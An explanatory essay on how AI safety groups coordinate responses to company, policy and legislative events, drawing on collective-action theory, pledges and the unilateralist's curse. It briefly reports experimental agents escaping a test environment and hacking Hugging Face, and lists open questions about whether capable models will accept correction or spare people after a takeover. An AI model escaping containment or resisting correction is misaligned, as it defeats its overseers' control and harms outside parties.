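# How the AI safety community coordinates its reactions to industry and policy events

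## The people and groups who react, and what coordinating means

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, advocacy groups, funders, writers and company employees who take the risk of severe harm from advanced AI seriously and want to reduce it. They focus much of their attention on the frontier AI companies, where some of them work. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models.

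Most of the worry comes from two ideas. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If the loop ran fast enough, superintelligence could arrive before anyone had learned to control it.

The AI safety community has no central body to direct its response when a company drops a promise or a legislature takes up a bill. Dozens of separate groups have to decide, often within days, whether to respond, what to say and whether to say it together. They coordinate to the extent that each group considers what the others are doing when it decides.

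### Who reacts

Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began mapping the field in spring 2022. According to *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023), most advocates of AI safety belonged to a few overlapping communities, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Ahmed also described a growing number of newcomers who had no ties to these communities but still passed through institutions the communities had shaped. Ahmed was a critic of the field who thought it neglected harms that AI already causes.

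These are the organisations a stranger meets first:

- The Center for AI Safety does research, publishes a newsletter and has a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.
- The Future of Life Institute is a well-funded think tank, best known, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* recalled, for a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months.
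- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, began with the mathematics of safe AI and now also takes its warnings to members of Congress.
- Encode AI, once a youth movement, lobbies for AI laws and helps other people organise their campaigns.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington and has ties to Public First, a network of committees that spend money on elections.
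- ControlAI lobbies lawmakers for AI regulation.
- PauseAI stages protests for a halt to advanced AI development and, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, forbids its members to do anything illegal.

AI companies employ safety staff, researchers who work to find and reduce the dangers of the models their employer builds. They know more than most outsiders and have more to lose by talking. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told reporters that people had long kept quiet for fear of looking too alarmist. People were starting to speak up when The Irish Times published *‘Gambling with our lives’* in September 2026.

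The community's funding comes from few sources. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which supplies more than half of the total, according to an estimate in *informal leadership structures and ai safety* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI may soon join it as donors, since both companies plan to sell shares to the public.

Much of the community argues in public on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Newsletters reach a wider audience. The Center for AI Safety writes its newsletter for people with no technical background. Six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026, and two weeks later *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explained the document to subscribers, along with the launch of a new campaign for an international slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes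 as Zvi, responds faster and at far greater length.

Journalists have tried to sort these people into camps, with mixed success because the camps overlap so much. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* separated "safetyists", who do the research and campaigning, from effective altruists, who mostly provide the money. But it then put Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, among the effective altruists.

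### What they react to

Incidents draw the widest response. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the platform. Four days later, Leong (2026) opened a public thread, *What should the EA community be doing now*, on how to use the sudden attention. Leong warned that such attention had faded after the launch of ChatGPT and would fade again.

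A change in company policy can also prompt a reaction. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, quit on 7 March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026). Resignations are also events that people react to, and the one that drew the most attention was Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic on 8 September 2026.

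Reacting to bills takes a different kind of work, because someone has to read them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which included preemption, a federal override of state laws on the same subject. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reported that more than 130 groups protested in a joint letter. When the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Zvi published a first assessment within days in *AI #179 Part 2*, and admitted that there had been no time for a full reading.

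The fifth kind of event is the executive order. President Biden's October 2023 order required AI developers to disclose information to the government, and President Trump later rescinded it. Groups also push for new orders. In May 2026, conservative organisations, joined by a representative of the Future of Life Institute, asked Trump for an order requiring safety tests before release, as The Decoder reported in *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

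One group's reaction often becomes an event that other groups react to. A week after the Hugging Face disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI advances. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported the request, and OpenAI and Anthropic each answered the employees in public posts. Coxon then named the hack as one reason for leaving. Coordination becomes worthwhile because anyone planning a response to an event like this is also planning for the responses of others.

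### Four degrees of coordination

People use the word "coordinate" for very different amounts of commitment, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one thing.

The loosest form of coordination is sharing information. Groups tell each other what they know and what they plan, but none has to change its own plans or help with another's. This prevents some accidents, such as two groups publishing rival letters in the same week.

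The next form of coordination is an agreement not to undercut one another. Each group keeps its own message, but none attacks an ally in public or endorses a deal that the others think is too weak. Outsiders can rarely observe such an agreement, because groups keep it by staying silent. The closest public evidence is a letter to the Senate dated 16 September 2026, which ARI (2026) published. The signers asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They called these the "minimum threshold" for a federal framework. A senator who offers less will have trouble finding a signer to praise the offer, although the letter doesn't forbid signers from doing so.

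A shared minimum can lead groups to reject a compromise that would improve safety. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan did not meet this minimum because it offered stronger federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thought the draft's safety gains were real, but prominent safety groups rejected it, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht feared that other politicians would learn from this to avoid new compromises altogether.

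The third degree of coordination is signing a joint text. Twenty organisations signed the same Senate letter, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode to Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI are not among them, though Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual. The reasons each group signed or didn't are not public, but the pattern is typical, because signatories must agree on the wording and every group has wording it won't endorse. Signing otherwise takes little beyond some staff time and some risk to reputation.

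Making sacrifices together is the most demanding degree of coordination. Each participant gives up money, a job, access to decision-makers or legal safety, and would regret doing so if the others backed out. Clear cases are scarce. Kalinowski and Coxon gave up their jobs separately. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute released a declaration with dozens of allies and began an $8 million advertising campaign, but the campaign was its own. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group of AI workers, is aiming for this degree of coordination. The Irish Times reported that its purpose is to help employees collectively hold a company to its safety commitments. The former OpenAI employee who announced the group asked those still in their jobs to think about how to use the leverage they have by staying.

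### Event coalitions and standing coalitions

In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, including both failed and successful attempts to build coalitions. They focused on event coalitions, which are sets of organisations that come together around one specific protest. They found that shared interests and a shared framing of the issue were necessary but not sufficient. The people representing each organisation also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and they had to make believable promises to deliver what they had pledged and to settle the quarrels that were bound to arise.

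The idea of an event coalition applies to fights over bills as well as to street protests. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. ARI says it helped to organise a coalition against the moratorium, which the Senate struck by 99 votes to 1. A pure event coalition would have dissolved after the vote, but Leicht argues that this one left commitments behind, because its members include child safety groups, labour unions and populists who would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. The alliance is therefore very good at blocking federal bills, but hard to turn towards passing one. If Leicht is right, a coalition without staff or written rules can still bind its members for years.

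A standing coalition has shared staff, rules or regular meetings, and its members expect it to outlast any single fight. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is one example. It has a chief executive, an executive director, a steering committee of five organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, and more than 50 members on four continents, including ARI. One of its five workstreams coordinates policy across state, federal and international efforts. Permanence makes members' promises more believable, since a group that breaks its word will have to face the others at the next meeting. It probably does less for speed, because members as varied as ARI and the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, are unlikely to agree overnight on a strongly worded statement about breaking news.

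### How a reaction comes together

Most reactions seem to begin in private conversation. After the July hack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, according to nine people interviewed for an article in The Irish Times. In September, people talked in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. One Anthropic employee wrote approvingly that Coxon "took the group chat public".

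Some of this coordination depends only on people being in the same place. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports from a picnic whose organiser chose a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that people from the two companies might meet there and work out a deal. A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon. A researcher from a software company called safety an engineering problem, and a protest organiser who had demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month strongly disagreed.

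Regular calls are more orderly. The Center for Existential Safety's *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call* is a monthly video meeting for leaders of organisations. Each attendee gives an update of 15 to 60 seconds, the whole group talks for up to half an hour, and small groups use the remaining time for private discussion. The rules include respecting privacy. Twenty-six people attended one such call, and the partial list of organisations includes only PauseAI from the seven groups introduced above, plus an Indian affiliate of Encode. The call therefore connects many small groups, and any coordination among the larger ones seems to happen elsewhere. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, the European Network for AI Safety also runs monthly calls, for people building up the field in Europe.

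When groups want to issue a joint text, one of them usually convenes the others. For a sign-on letter, a few organisations write a draft, circulate it to possible signers, accept or reject their changes, and send the letter to a decision-maker under everyone's names. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, convened the June 2026 letter. Longer texts may start with a meeting in person. About 90 people met at a New Orleans hotel in early January 2026 without knowing beforehand who else would be there, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report in The Verge. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March with ControlAI and PauseAI among the signers.

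The last step is the release. Under an embargo, reporters receive the text early and promise not to publish before an agreed time, so that their articles appear with the letter. A convener can also give one outlet the first look, which makes prominent coverage there more likely. In September 2026, more than two dozen groups from left and right did this with a letter urging the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. Gold (2026) reported the letter first, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Newsletters and forums then pass the argument on. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gathered reactions to the July hack, including suggestions for what a single company could do, such as declaring its support for a coordinated slowdown.

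The names, dates and conveners of published letters are on record, but accounts of chats and dinners depend on what participants, often anonymous, choose to tell reporters. Outsiders rarely learn who saw a draft, who refused to sign or who asked whom to keep quiet. Coordination therefore looks more successful than it is, because a letter that never found enough signers leaves no trace. Levi and Murphy were able to compare failed coalitions with successful ones, but nobody has yet published a comparable study of the AI safety community.

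Opponents fill the gap with inference. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by a student newspaper, went further and alleged a premeditated campaign running from the July hack to September. Much of its evidence is about ties between people, such as shared funders, former jobs and old EA Forum accounts. Some of the details are wrong (it says the investor Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, whose chair is Max Tegmark). The accurate ones show that people in a small field know one another, which would be true with or without a plan. The timing it documents around Coxon's resignation is better evidence, since a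 newspaper interview and the first reposts from allies came within minutes of the announcement. But Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* has a simpler explanation from Coxon, who described deciding alone to leave and then taking advice from people in the community. That is coordination of a publicity launch, but not evidence that anyone planned the events of the summer.

### Nobody speaks for the community

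No person or body has the authority to commit the AI safety community to anything. *informal leadership structures and ai safety* argues that the community should not be content with this. Where there are no formal leaders, informal ones take over. The post names Coefficient Giving, which has influence through its money, Anthropic, through its prestige, and the circle around Constellation, a research centre where staff of several safety organisations share offices and settle a good deal over lunch. None of them asked for the role, and the post credits them all with good work, but it objects that nobody chose them and so nobody can dismiss them. The press also picks its own spokespeople for the community, which resents them, and they may resent the job just as much.

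It proposes explicit leadership as the remedy, but the replies show that this is far off. One commenter sketched a parliament with a limited mandate, short terms and seats for each faction. Another brought up the biblical warning to the Israelites about what a king would do to them. In the most awkward reply, a commenter asked whether those who want to ban advanced AI and those who want to make it safe even belong to the same community, and whether they should have the same leaders.

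Leicht would prefer more organisations to a single leader. Leicht argues that if a handful of connected groups represent AI safety, opponents can raise money against one target, and a politician who dislikes those groups' other positions has no one else to work with. Leicht also thinks no one yet knows the best policy, so uniting behind one would mean betting everything on weakly held beliefs. Leicht sets out the case for consolidation too, which is that scattered efforts lose to well-funded opponents and that somebody has to choose the right approach and push hard for it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, made a more modest suggestion to Transformer. She said the different groups could meet regularly and look for a single shared goal, as climate campaigners did with limiting warming. Many people worried about AI doubt that such a goal exists.

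## Why people who agree may still fail to act together

Groups that share a goal can still fail to act on it. Each may leave the work to the others, hold back for fear of acting alone, or not know that the others are ready. A group can also do damage by acting alone when everyone else has good reason to wait. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have separate theories of these failures, and a remedy for one failure can make another worse.

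### Free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will naturally work together to advance it. His argument concerns collective goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who did not help provide them. A farmer gains from higher crop prices, for example, even if other farmers did all the lobbying. Taking such a benefit without contributing is called free riding. Olson concluded that a large group of rational, self-interested people will not provide itself with a collective good unless someone coerces the members or rewards those who contribute.

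Suppose twenty groups oppose a bill, and each must decide whether to put 50 hours of staff time into a joint letter against it. Each group's 50 hours would improve the result by an amount worth 10 hours to each of the twenty. If all of them help, each spends 50 hours and gets back the equivalent of 200. But a group that stays out while the other nineteen work gets the equivalent of 190 without spending any time, and its own 50 hours would have brought it only 10 more. Every group can see that it does better by staying out, so nobody writes the letter.

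Olson's theory only partly fits AI safety groups, because they exist to help other people. A group that counts the gain to all twenty would get 200 hours' worth of good from 50 hours of work, so it should contribute. Olson thought that even unselfish people would hold back in a large group because one member's contribution is too small to notice, and he compared it to fighting a flood with a pail. But that holds only if a gain too small to notice counts as zero, and small gains to very many people can add up to a large one. Olson also conceded that his theory was of little help with philanthropic lobbies. In a footnote, he allowed that people working for a utopia might rationally contribute, because even a tiny share of an infinite benefit can be worth the effort. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can reason similarly.

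Free riding probably explains more about how these groups act as organisations than about what the people in them believe. An organisation has to raise money and keep its access to politicians, and it gets less credit for working on another group's letter than for running its own campaign. Signing takes little time, so groups are probably more likely to shirk the drafting and the later visits to congressional offices. Olson also noticed that in small groups, the member with the most at stake tends to do more than its share and may provide the collective good alone if it must. A letter's convener can easily end up in that position.

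Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. Friendship and reputation can serve as selective incentives, though mainly in groups small enough for members to meet face to face. The AI safety community's leading members share offices and dinners, so they can put plenty of this kind of pressure on one another.

### Fear of acting alone

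Some people would gladly do their share but don't want to waste the effort. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to stop a flood. A resident can stay at home either to free ride on the others' work or because he expects nobody else to turn up and half a dike is useless. Even if no resident would ever knowingly free ride, the town may still flood, because none of them knows this about the others and so each lacks assurance that the rest will come.

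In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe calls situations of this second kind coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part as long as enough others do. Convincing people that the others will take part is therefore enough, whereas free riders need a change in their incentives.

The distinction matters because news of a large turnout encourages people who fear being alone but gives free riders an excuse to stay home. *Protests as strategic games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on Hong Kong's antiauthoritarian movement, which showed that people can become less inclined to protest when they expect more others to march. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* explains this result with a model in which free riding dominates when a movement's goal is modest, and coordination dominates when the goal is to topple a regime. If that carries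 over to AI, announcing that forty groups have signed a letter about reporting rules may lead another group not to sign, while news of wide support for a mass walkout may encourage employees to join it.

### Thresholds

People also differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or proportion a person's threshold. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. A teacher without tenure, for instance, will probably have a higher threshold for joining a strike than a colleague with tenure.

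In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square each have a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody joins the first person and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

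If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) is the share who have acted by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Small changes in the distribution of thresholds can move that stopping point a long way. Granovetter modelled 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25 and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation grew towards roughly 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above that value, it jumped to nearly 100.

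Chance has the same effect. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city whose population has evenly spread thresholds, 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% will contain exactly one such person and nobody who would follow them. Just over half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter.

So it is risky to infer opinions from behaviour. If staff at one AI company sign a protest and staff at another stay silent, the two groups may hold almost identical views and differ only in whether a few people were willing to go second or third. Friendships also affect who joins. In Granovetter's example, someone will join once half the crowd has, but counts each friend as two strangers. If 48 of 100 people have joined, including 15 of this person's 20 friends, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so they join.

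In this model, people watch what others do and then respond. Real people can also tell each other beforehand what they would be willing to do. Chwe studied groups whose members share their thresholds through a social network, and concluded that bandwagon models like this one overstate how fragile collective action is.

### Common knowledge

Telling people is not always enough, though. If each person will act only when others do, each needs to know that the others got the message, that the others know everyone else got it, and so on. Chwe calls a fact known in this way common knowledge. For example, everyone openly copied on an email can see who else was openly copied, but people who are blind-copied can't see each other.

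Without common knowledge, people can be badly wrong about what their neighbours think. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area favoured it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Something similar could happen at an AI company if most of its researchers were worried but each thought that few others were.

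Chwe uses a four-person example to show how much the pattern of friendships matters. Each person will act if at least two others do, but knows only whether their own friends are willing. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev form a square, so that Ann's friends are Ben and Dev, and Ben's are Ann and Cara. Ann knows that she, Ben and Dev are all willing, which would be enough people. But she doesn't know whether Cara is willing, so she can't tell whether Ben has found a second person to act with. She stays at home, and the others do too, for the same reason. Now suppose there are still four friendships, but Ann, Ben and Cara all know one another and Dev knows only Cara. Ann, Ben and Cara act, because each knows that the other two are willing and that those two know it of each other.

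Acquaintances who move in different circles are better at spreading news, but close friends who know each other's friends are better at creating common knowledge. The AI safety community's private chats and shared offices are also good at creating common knowledge, at least among the people in them.

A public list of signatures can create common knowledge among strangers. Each reader sees who has signed and knows that other readers see it too, so people who worried in private learn that others share their concern and that everyone can see this. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI made such a list visible to the whole field. A short list can discourage people, however, because it makes it common knowledge that few were willing to sign. The first signers also have to take the risk of signing before there is a list to show them who else is willing.

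### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge removes most of that risk. Suppose ten employees would each sign a protest letter if at least five others did. If they have to sign openly, all ten stay silent because nobody will go first. Then an organiser they trust privately asks each of them whether they would sign on that condition, and promises to publish nothing unless it is met. All ten say yes, so the organiser publishes their names, without anyone having changed their views. Max Tegmark's offer of conditional signatures uses this idea.

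The method also works when people require different numbers of others to join them. The largest group that will act has k members, where k is the largest number for which at least k people each require no more than k − 1 others. An organiser can find this group by starting with everyone and repeatedly removing anyone whose condition the remaining group doesn't meet, until no one else needs removing.

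Suppose nine of ten employees will each sign only if enough others do, with minimums of 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 8, 8 and 9 others, and the tenth refuses to sign at all. The organiser removes the tenth, which leaves each of the nine with eight others, too few for the person who wanted nine. Removing that person leaves each of the remaining eight with seven others, so the two who wanted eight drop out as well. The last six have five others each, which is enough for all of them, and the organiser publishes their names. If signing had been public from the start, nobody would have signed, because everyone wanted at least three others to sign first.

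This rule also changes the outcome for Granovetter's altered crowd. A riot that has to grow one person at a time stops because nobody has a threshold of 1. But if all 100 people gave their thresholds to an organiser as pledges, every pledge's condition would be met and all 100 would act.

The pledges have to be honest and binding. An employee who would be content with five others might ask for fifty in the hope of a bigger letter, and so help prevent a smaller one. The pledges also have to be confidential, because a leak exposes an employee before enough others have joined to protect them. Tabarrok showed that even a small burden on pledging can make the scheme fail. If the town's mayor promises to start work on the dike only when everyone has agreed, it makes sense for everyone to agree. But if residents have to walk to the town hall to do so, and each expects the others not to bother, it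 is just as reasonable for everyone to stay home.

Simple pledges don't prevent free riding either. Olson considered a vote in which members promise to contribute if nearly all the others do, and thought it would fail. A member who expects enough others to promise can keep quiet and still benefit. If the organiser requires everyone to promise, any member can hold out for a bribe, which in a coalition might be a change to the wording.

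Tabarrok invented the dominant assurance contract, which pays a bonus to people who signed up if the plan fails. *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes a simple case in which a project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Suppose an entrepreneur asks each of the ten for $80, will go ahead only if all ten accept, and otherwise pays $5 to everyone who accepted. Someone who accepts gains $20 if all the others accept and $5 otherwise, while someone who refuses gets nothing. Accepting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the others do.

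That result depends on the entrepreneur knowing what the project is worth to people and needing all of them to contribute. If fewer than ten are enough, some can free ride again, although the project still goes ahead. When people's valuations are private and spread evenly over a wide range, the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts* casts doubt on whether such contracts can raise much money in practice, for the similar reason that it is hard to find many people who value a project above some known minimum. Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that the bonuses worked in laboratory experiments. They would work better for a fund to support employees who resign than for a protest letter, because the letter's signatures would look bought.

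### The unilateralist's curse

All these remedies make it easier to act, which is a mistake if the action is harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examined cases in which any one of several people can take a step that affects them all. Their estimates of its value will differ, and the most optimistic person will take it. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, even when nobody is selfish or systematically biased. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize.

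In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and guessed correctly that other scientists were close to the same discovery. He first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he feared a German bomb, and a talk with colleagues set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. An AI safety group faces the same kind of choice, usually with less at stake, when it considers leaking a document or praising a bill that its allies think is too weak.

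Suppose an action is really worth −1, and each group's estimate of its value has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1 and happens 16% of the time. If N groups can each act alone, and each has a chance p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five groups, that is 58%. If the five vote and follow the majority, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 3%.

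Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because any one member can block a good plan. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. If an action is worth +1 and all five groups must agree, it goes ahead only 42% of the time. A statement faces the same odds when every member must approve every word.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the groups want the same thing, that their errors don't lean in a shared direction, and that the action has the same value whoever takes it. They also assume that each group judges for itself without considering why the others have held back. Their most important assumption is that the errors are independent, meaning that one group's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

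Independence is hard to believe in for a community whose members read the same newsletters, depend on a few funders and eat lunch together. The same calculation with shared errors gives quite different results for five groups:

| | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action (−1) happens if any one group may act | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Harmful action (−1) happens if a majority must agree | 3% | 11% | 16% |
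| Good action (+1) happens if all must agree | 42% | 59% | 84% |

The more the groups make the same errors, the less danger there is from a lone optimist, because there are fewer separate chances to go wrong. But the vote also becomes less informative. If five groups took their view from one briefing, their unanimous support gives an outsider little more evidence than one group's support would. The friendships that help people act together therefore also make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

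### When to defer to the others

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation become less willing to act, or to block others, on their own judgement. They can share their evidence first, though this takes time and may spread the information in dispute. They can also hold a vote, or imagine how one would go. Or each group can require a higher estimated value before it acts. If the value of possible actions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do, the best threshold for four groups is an estimate of about 1. With that threshold, the chance that someone takes the action worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. The groups don't have to communicate to use this method, but each needs a rough idea of how many others there are.

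Parts of the AI safety community take this advice seriously. The EA Forum's reference entry on the unilateralist's curse, which Schubert (2022) edited, suggests deciding as a group, deliberating before acting and adopting a norm of deferring to other members. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a law of group action, because those who know they are fallible will already be more careful.

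The hardest case for the principle is the whistleblower. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with clearance to read them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this example and admit that the principle might not have improved history as a whole, an admission that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, that the imagined vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this pressure.

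That last point also limits the principle today. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as they should, in which case a deliberate rule would make them conform too much. AI company employees could lose salaries and friendships by speaking out, so many probably need no further reason for caution.

Whether it is wise to defer to others depends largely on how they reached their view. Suppose four groups share a single source, so that they are right or wrong together, while a fifth has its own document and makes errors half as large. For an action worth +1, the four are right 84% of the time and the fifth 98%. A majority vote always follows the four. Ellsberg's colleagues had read the same secret files he had, so a dissenter in his position can't simply claim to know more. But an employee who has seen a test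 result no outsider has seen should give little weight to outsiders who think there is nothing to report.

Silence is also poor evidence of what colleagues think. Someone who imagines how they would vote has to guess from their behaviour, which thresholds and pluralistic ignorance make misleading. Forty quiet colleagues may think a protest unwise, or each may be waiting for five others to join first. An organiser can find out which by asking them privately, as when collecting pledges.

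The case for waiting is much stronger when other groups have examined the same evidence separately, have openly disagreed, and would be affected by a result that nobody can reverse. It is stronger still when the wait has a fixed end. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broadly agreed guidelines for continuing the work. A group that disagrees with its allies about an AI bill could likewise promise not to act until a fixed date, although with a vote a week away the date would have to be very soon.

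## Opposed strategies, different funders and the division of labour

The case for deferring to one's allies assumes that everyone wants the same result. Nearly everyone in the AI safety community wants to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree so much about how to do it that one person's success can look to another like part of the danger. For example, some protesters outside Anthropic think an engineer who joins the company to make its models safer is helping to build the technology they fear.

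### Stop the race, or make it safer

In October 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute named the two sides of this disagreement in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", while Camp B doesn't want to race at all. On his account, people in Camp A think somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, because of market pressure, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should get there first. People in Camp B think that nobody could control it, or that whoever did would have far too much power. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which a firm can't sell until independent experts have approved them. Tegmark belongs to Camp B and hoped that the 2025 statement against superintelligence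 would make the split visible.

Few people in Camp A would describe it that way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic as a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Amodei argues that if Anthropic shows that a careful developer can also make money, its rivals will have to compete on safety, in a "race to the top". A commenter under Tegmark's post who leaned towards Camp A defended it on other grounds, saying that calls for a worldwide ban ignored how hard it is to get hostile governments to agree on anything. The commenter would have taken such calls more seriously if they had looked like an existing arms treaty, and doubted that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence, since people can learn from models that fall just short of it.

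Other commenters objected to the labels. One worried that naming the groups would entrench them, and thought the title's "which side" encouraged polarisation. Another proposed a third group for people who are unsure which approach will work and want both to have enough resources. Someone replied that this group was "fake", because hardly anyone who claims the position acts on it. That goes too far, since Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues from inside Anthropic that safe development depends on better safety methods, better ways of measuring risk, and restraining capabilities when necessary.

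Camp B is itself divided between people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it once someone can build it safely. Several commenters thought this disagreement could wait, because both groups want a moratorium first. Until there is one, they put ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI, a smaller and more confrontational protest group, on the same side.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply posted soon after Tegmark's, classifies work rather than people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through an international agreement, so that humanity can build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. Someone working on either plan can still want the other to succeed. A researcher who thinks Plan 1 is unlikely to work can still say publicly that it would be good if it did, and the post criticises the many who won't.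 It attributes this partly to social pressure, because sincere safety researchers often work beside people who want to be first for the status and have persuaded themselves that they would be the safest. Asking which side everyone is on might push these two groups closer together.

The plans conflict more in politics than in research. A better method for catching a deceptive model doesn't make a treaty harder to reach. But a lobbyist can't easily tell a senator both that the leading company has the danger under control and that it must stop. The plans also conflict because, as one commenter pointed out, people who trust their own safety work and aren't trying to stop the race have a reason to speed up.

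Sincere people end up on different plans largely because they make different predictions. A commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed several that remained in dispute even after long conversations in which each side understood the other:

- Will highly capable models still accept correction from people?
- Will AI improve itself so abruptly that the next training run could be the last?
- Would an AI that had taken over care about people even slightly, enough to leave them some room?
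- Would a long pause become unstable, or produce a bureaucracy that stifles research of every kind?
- Will governments agree to a slowdown before they have seen a frightening demonstration?

Someone who is unsure about most of these questions can reasonably prefer Plan 2 without being greedy or careless. The commenter, who was mainly working towards international coordination, was less than 75% confident in the pessimistic answer to each of the technical questions.

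### Whether to back the most careful company

By late 2026 the argument had narrowed to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, its newsletter of 10 November, described a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. In practice the second option usually means supporting Anthropic.

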